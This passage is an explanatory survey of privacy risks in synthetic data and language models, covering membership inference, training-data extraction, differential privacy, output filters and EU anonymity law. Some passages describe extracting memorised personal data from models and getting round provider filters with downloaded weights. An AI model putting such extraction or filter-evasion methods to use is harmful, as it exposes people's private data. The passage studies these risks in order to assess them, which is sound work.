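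Membership inference can behave differently. In Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, the MAMA-MIA attack, which exploits knowledge of the generator, kept improving on one dataset well beyond ε = 10. The results for MST were:

| Epsilon | Reconstruction score, Adult (random forest) | Membership AUC, demographic data | Membership AUC, housing data |
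|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.502 | 0.517 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 0.547 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 0.614 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 0.789 | 0.719 |
| 1,000 | 25.4 | 0.832 | 0.691 |

The datasets and table sizes differ, so only the trends are comparable. On the housing data, membership inference against MST also levelled off, at around ε = 100.

Golob and colleagues attribute the plateau in reconstruction to limits on what the generators can represent. With almost no noise, MST's counts for each chosen pair of columns are nearly exact, but it still has no counts for combinations of three or more columns. It may record how many patients in their sixties have sarcoidosis, but not how many of them live in postcode 4021. Membership inference needs less detail, because if Brandt is the only patient with a certain pair of values, an almost exact count of 1 instead of 0 can reveal that she is in the data.

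This explanation is plausible, but the plateau may partly reflect the limits of the attacks. On the housing data, an older membership attack stayed close to guessing against MST at every epsilon, while MAMA-MIA reached 0.719, so the older attack alone would have shown a plateau from the start. The reconstruction attacks didn't use knowledge of which pairs MST had chosen, and Golob and colleagues expect attacks with that knowledge to be stronger. A data holder should therefore not treat all values of ε above 10 as equally safe.

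### Whether large models would show the same plateau

There is little reason to expect reconstruction from a language model to level off near ε = 10. MST cannot store a complete row, however little noise it adds, but a language model can store long passages, as ordinary models do. As the noise falls, extraction should keep increasing until it reaches the level that the same training would produce without differential privacy. That level may be low for text that the model processes once among trillions of tokens, but there is no particular reason for extraction to reach it near ε = 10.

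In a small experiment that supports this, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes and varied how often each fact occurred per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 1,311, it learned only facts that occurred at least 7 or 30 times (the paper gives both figures), and at ε = 30, only those that occurred 60 times. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even those.

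So most of the change came in the range where reconstruction from tables hardly varied. The experiment used an old model, with only five facts at each frequency, and it measured learning of repeated facts, not extraction of a person's record. It cannot show where a large model's risk would level off, but it is a reason not to borrow the figure of 10 from tables. Golob and colleagues describe their plateau as an empirical regularity and note that nobody has tested it on generators trained with DP-SGD or on private synthesis with language models.

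### Pretraining on public data

Because private pretraining is so demanding, developers often apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning a model that was pretrained on web text without it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that public data can be sensitive too. For example, a relative might have posted Brandt's diagnosis on a forum without asking her.

The model may increase the post's exposure even though anyone can already read it. The forum may delete the post later, but a copy of the model will not change. A model that answers questions about Brandt by name may also expose the post to people who would never have found it. The argument that a model reveals nothing new by repeating public text is stronger for news reports and encyclopaedia articles than for everything a web crawler can reach.

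*VaultGemma* points out that private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, so calling the resulting model "private" can create a false sense of security. Ramesh and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on topics from pretraining was about the same with and without differential privacy. If the added noise leaves general knowledge intact, it probably leaves memorised telephone numbers intact too, though they did not test this.

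Private fine-tuning is still useful. A hospital is mainly responsible for its own letters, and a guarantee for those letters is valuable as long as the hospital states what the guarantee covers. The hospital should also check whether any of the letters were already in the pretraining data, because the guarantee gives those letters little protection.

Synthetic tables can draw on public data too. The winner of the NIST contest, a forerunner of MST, chose which pairs of columns to link using 1940 census records from Colorado, which the organisers treated as public. MST chooses the pairs privately, and McKenna and colleagues calculate that it would also have won. The privacy risk from public data is lower here because the census records influenced which columns to link but did not put anyone's row into the output.

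### Privacy and false statements

Ramesh and colleagues also argue that differential privacy makes language models hallucinate more, meaning that they state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI and science topics written after its pretraining data ends. They then asked the model to write articles on those topics and had another model check each claim against the original article. The share of supported claims was:

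| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

The private models did worse than the non-private one, but about as well as the model before fine-tuning. The simplest explanation is that noise stopped them from learning most of the new facts, rather than making them less truthful than before. Differential privacy is partly meant to have this effect, because the training procedure does not distinguish private facts from useful ones that appear equally rarely. This is still a problem in practice, because a model that has not learned a fact often generates a false one.

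Some evidence suggests that differential privacy may also make generated text less factual. Private fine-tuning spread the model's probability over more tokens, and in a simple simulation, adding noise to word-pair counts produced more false statements. Human reviewers compared 30 pairs of articles, and among the more accurate ones they found support for 54% of the claims without privacy and 32% at ε = 16. The sample is small, but the drop is larger than the automatic scores indicate.

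VaultGemma also produced fewer supported claims than ordinary Gemma models. On AI topics it scored 43.2%, against 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. On science topics it did no better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released before the articles existed.

Noise also creates false figures in tables, such as the 116 extra women and girls at school in the census example. But if the data holder publishes the noise level, an analyst can estimate the error in a count. A doctor reading a fluent summary from a privately trained model has no comparable way to tell which sentences to distrust.

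### Filters

Some providers rely instead on a filter that blocks outputs matching the training data. Vendors apply similar filters to synthetic tables, and both kinds can let private information through. A filter for exact matches may pass Brandt's letter with a few words changed, or a paraphrase that gives her diagnosis. Yao and colleagues found that synthetic tables without near-copies still leaked membership.

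A filter that checks output against the training data can itself leak information about that data. If an attacker gets a chatbot to repeat a suspected sentence from Brandt's letter and the filter blocks it, the attacker learns that the sentence is probably in the data. The model's differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover that response, because the filter used the real records. A filter that blocks anything resembling a telephone number, without using those records, is post-processing, so the guarantee still holds.

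Filters can still help with text that a per-sequence guarantee protects poorly, such as a letter copied on hundreds of websites. They also need much less compute than private pretraining and do not remove useful facts from the model. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter, whereas the noise added during training affects every copy.

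## Whether a trained model counts as anonymous in European law

A hospital that publishes a synthetic table or a model's weights also has to work out whether European data protection law covers the release. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR therefore does not restrict what anyone does with an anonymous release. Otherwise, anyone who uses the release for their own purposes needs a legal basis, and Ilse Brandt may be able to demand that they delete her data. Deleting her row from a table is easy, but removing her data from a model's weights may require retraining the model.

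### Three tests for anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national data protection authorities agree on common guidance, set out three tests in a draft of 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update the guidance from 2014. The EDPB invited comments until 30 October, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The tests are:

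- No Record Isolation: the data must not contain "a unique combination of attribute values that relate to a single individual".
- No Linkage: as the law firm William Fry summarises it, nobody can link a record, "with certainty or high likelihood", to a record about the same person in another dataset. Data will probably pass if "the information has not been recorded elsewhere" and does not correlate with similar information that has.
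- No Inference: data passes if "no specific and meaningful inference can be drawn from the given data".

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but only if further analysis shows that the failure does not let anyone identify a person.

An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must depend on the released data rather than on general knowledge or patterns in the population. Ideally, the EDPB would have the data holder trace how the inference arises. If that isn't possible, the data holder can produce the release twice, with and without the person's records, and try the inference on both versions. If it works equally well on both, it does not come from that person's data. The definition of differential privacy uses the same comparison,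 and so do attacks with reference models.

The EDPB thereby accepts that data can be anonymous even if someone can infer general patterns from it. In one of its examples, the records can still be anonymous when a bank learns from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and applies this to a new applicant who is not in the records. By the same reasoning, if an insurer uses a table of other patients to infer that Brandt has sarcoidosis, the inference is personal data about her, but the table does not become personal data. The 2014 guidance had seemed to count such patterns against treating a release as anonymous.

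The EDPB draft is stricter about averages, because an attack that works on only one person still counts. One exposed person makes the whole dataset personal unless the data holder treats the exposed records separately, and nobody can separate records in a model's weights. But the attacker also has to know which guess is right. In another example, an attack infers salaries at a large organisation and is right with real confidence about only one employee. The attacker cannot tell which one, so the data does not fail the test.

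Anonymity can also depend on who holds the data, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB*. Patient records without names may be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for an independent research institute that cannot identify anyone. A hospital that publishes data has to consider everyone who might download it.

### When a model may be called anonymous

The EDPB had already dealt with AI models in December 2024, at the request of the Irish authority. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and someone may be able to get it out. A model built to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For other models, two likelihoods must both be "insignificant"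 for every person in the training data:

1. the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
2. the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident

The data protection authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, time and technology involved. It may expect more testing of a published model than of one that only employees can use. Filters on outputs make it less likely that queries will reveal personal data, but they may not make it less likely that someone with access to the model will extract the data directly.

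The developer has to provide evidence that the model is anonymous, which can include how it chose and filtered the training data, whether it used differential privacy and how the model withstood test attacks. The EDPB warns that passing such tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also lists the ratio of training data to parameters as useful documentation, but the images extracted from Stable Diffusion show that this ratio is of little use for judging the risk to any one person.

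The classification also affects companies that had no part in the training. Suppose a developer trained a model on Brandt's letter without a legal basis, and another company wants to use the model. If the model contains personal data, that company should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous and its operation involves no other personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its use, despite the unlawful training.

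### The Hamburg authority's argument

Five months before that opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (DPA) had argued that language models store no personal data at all. The argument in the Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) runs as follows:

1. Software cuts text into tokens before training. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller".
2. The model does not keep the text. It keeps numbers that describe how tokens relate, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. (*Mühe* is German for effort.)
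3. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because they point to particular people or their belongings. Tokens, and the relationships between them, do not.
4. The weights therefore contain nothing that relates to a person, whatever means an attacker has.

On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data. Brandt could demand that a company correct what its chatbot writes about her, but she would have no rights over the weights. The GDPR would still cover the training and the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

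The third step does not hold for memorised text. A document can relate to Brandt even though none of its individual characters does. "Ller" follows "Mü" because many people are called Müller, but if "sarcoidosis" follows the opening of Brandt's discharge letter only because the model was trained on that letter, the weights contain information about her. General patterns of language also cannot plausibly explain the book passages that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised.

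The Hamburg DPA also responds to extraction attacks by pointing out that an output can match the training data by coincidence. This is correct, and it is the reason for running a matched comparison. The DPA adds that, under the Court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort, and that extraction may fail both conditions. Attackers need expertise, time and the training data to check their results against. The DPA notes that the $200 cost of the attack on ChatGPT leaves out the researchers' work and the nine terabytes of text they used for checking. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might also break German criminal law.

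These points have some force for a closed chatbot but much less for published weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can avoid the provider's filters and search for memorised text with little computation. An attacker can sometimes check the extracted text without the training data, for example by ringing a telephone number. The EDPB observes in its 2026 draft that most known re-identification techniques need few resources, and it expects AI agents to reduce that need further. It also declines to treat a contractual ban as a ban by law, so a licence that forbids extraction would not by itself make the weights anonymous.

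The EDPB's approach fits the evidence on extraction better, but few developers could show that they meet its standard. Even a test on a million passages, like VaultGemma's, cannot rule out rare leaks, and web training data may include text about hundreds of millions of people. Some models would fail without any attack, because a chatbot may answer a question about where a local doctor lives if a dozen web pages give her home address. Under a strict reading of the opinion, few general-purpose chatbots would count as anonymous, and people who download open weights could become responsible for personal data that they cannot find or delete. The Hamburg position avoids this outcome, which is a practical argument for changing the rules but does not show that the weights contain no personal data.

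Under the EDPB's approach, a model that has memorised personal data can still be anonymous if nobody has a realistic way to extract it. The model might therefore count as anonymous if sampling would practically never produce Brandt's letter, as with many of the book passages in Llama 3.1 70B, unless an attacker could find her diagnosis by comparing the model's probabilities for different diseases.

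The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two. In its view, a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised because they occurred often in training. Retrieving them requires the right prompt, and whether anyone is likely to use that prompt depends on the application. This view is closer to the technical evidence than the Hamburg view, although the attack on GPT-2 showed that memorisation does not always require frequent repetition.

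### What copyright courts have decided about weights

Courts have disagreed on a related question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. It took the same view of a music generator in *GEMA v Suno* in July 2026. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that a model has copied a work if one can get the original out of it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. The Hamburg authority argues, among other things, that no key can restore the training data completely. The court's comparison weakens that argument, because a JPEG does not restore the original photograph completely either.

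London's High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce its training images. Judging by extraction attacks, this is a fair description of nearly all of them, but not of the 109 that researchers recovered. The Munich court, by contrast, was considering particular songs. Neither court was deciding what counts as personal data.

### The three tests on a table and on a language model

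The EDPB's tests grew out of work on tables, and only one of them carries over to weights without being restated.

| Test | Synthetic table | Language model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Does any row reproduce a real patient's unique combination of values? | No rows to inspect. Restated: can anyone extract such a combination? |
| No Linkage | Can anyone match that row to another record about the same patient? | Nothing to match yet. Restated: can anyone link the extracted text to a person? |
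| No Inference | Does an inference about Brandt depend on her row? | Does an inference about Brandt depend on the documents about her? |

Most rows in a wide synthetic table are unique, but this is harmless if they describe no real person. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, so the first two tests matter mainly for near-copies of real rows. A table can pass both tests and still reveal who was in the training data, as the tables with the value "Holland-Netherlands" did. The EDPB treats membership inference as a possible failure of No Inference, for example when a dataset reveals that someone belongs to a rowing club.

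The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on the same day, recommend that developers consider training on synthetic data instead of personal data. This advice has the same weakness, since it protects people only if the synthetic data does not itself leak.

The first two tests mean little if applied literally to weights. The EDPB accepted in its opinion that models usually "do not contain records that may be directly isolated or linked", so every such model would pass, however much it had memorised. The tests are useful if applied to text that someone can extract, with a matched comparison to rule out lucky guesses. Linking that text to a person may be easier than linking a table row, because a discharge letter usually includes the patient's name, and text from the web has, by definition, been recorded elsewhere.

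The No Inference criterion has a clear meaning for both kinds of release, and the EDPB discusses AI models and synthetic data together under it. The EDPB says both represent correlations in the original data, and notes that someone can query a synthetic table or prompt a model to learn something new about a particular person.

A hospital can run this test on a table generator by refitting it without Brandt's row, but a developer cannot retrain a large language model for each person. As a fallback, the EDPB accepts evidence that the inference could have come from general knowledge. For a model fine-tuned on hospital letters, the model before fine-tuning can provide this evidence. If it predicts "sarcoidosis" from a mention of prednisolone and swollen lymph nodes as confidently as the fine-tuned model does, the prediction probably does not depend on Brandt's letter.

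The comparison also requires removing all the data about a person. This is easy when a table has patient numbers, but nobody can reliably find every document in web text that mentions Brandt. A differential privacy guarantee for each sequence, like VaultGemma's, does not resolve the EDPB's question about someone who appears in many sequences. A guarantee for each patient, with a small epsilon, would come much closer to resolving it.

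It is also unclear how large a difference the data must make, since the EDPB refers to a "significantly different" belief about the person without giving a number. In the income test on TabDDPM, attacks did clearly better on people in the training data than on similar people outside it. As in the salary example, the attacker cannot tell which correct guesses come from memorisation. But a lender might act on every guess at that level of accuracy, and being in the training data would then leave people more exposed.

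### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would have written into the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can.

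The member states did not adopt that change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's October 2026 position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or otherwise separating the data from what identifies people). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the final text may differ. A narrower definition would most help companies that run someone else's model and have no training data to compare the model's outputs with.
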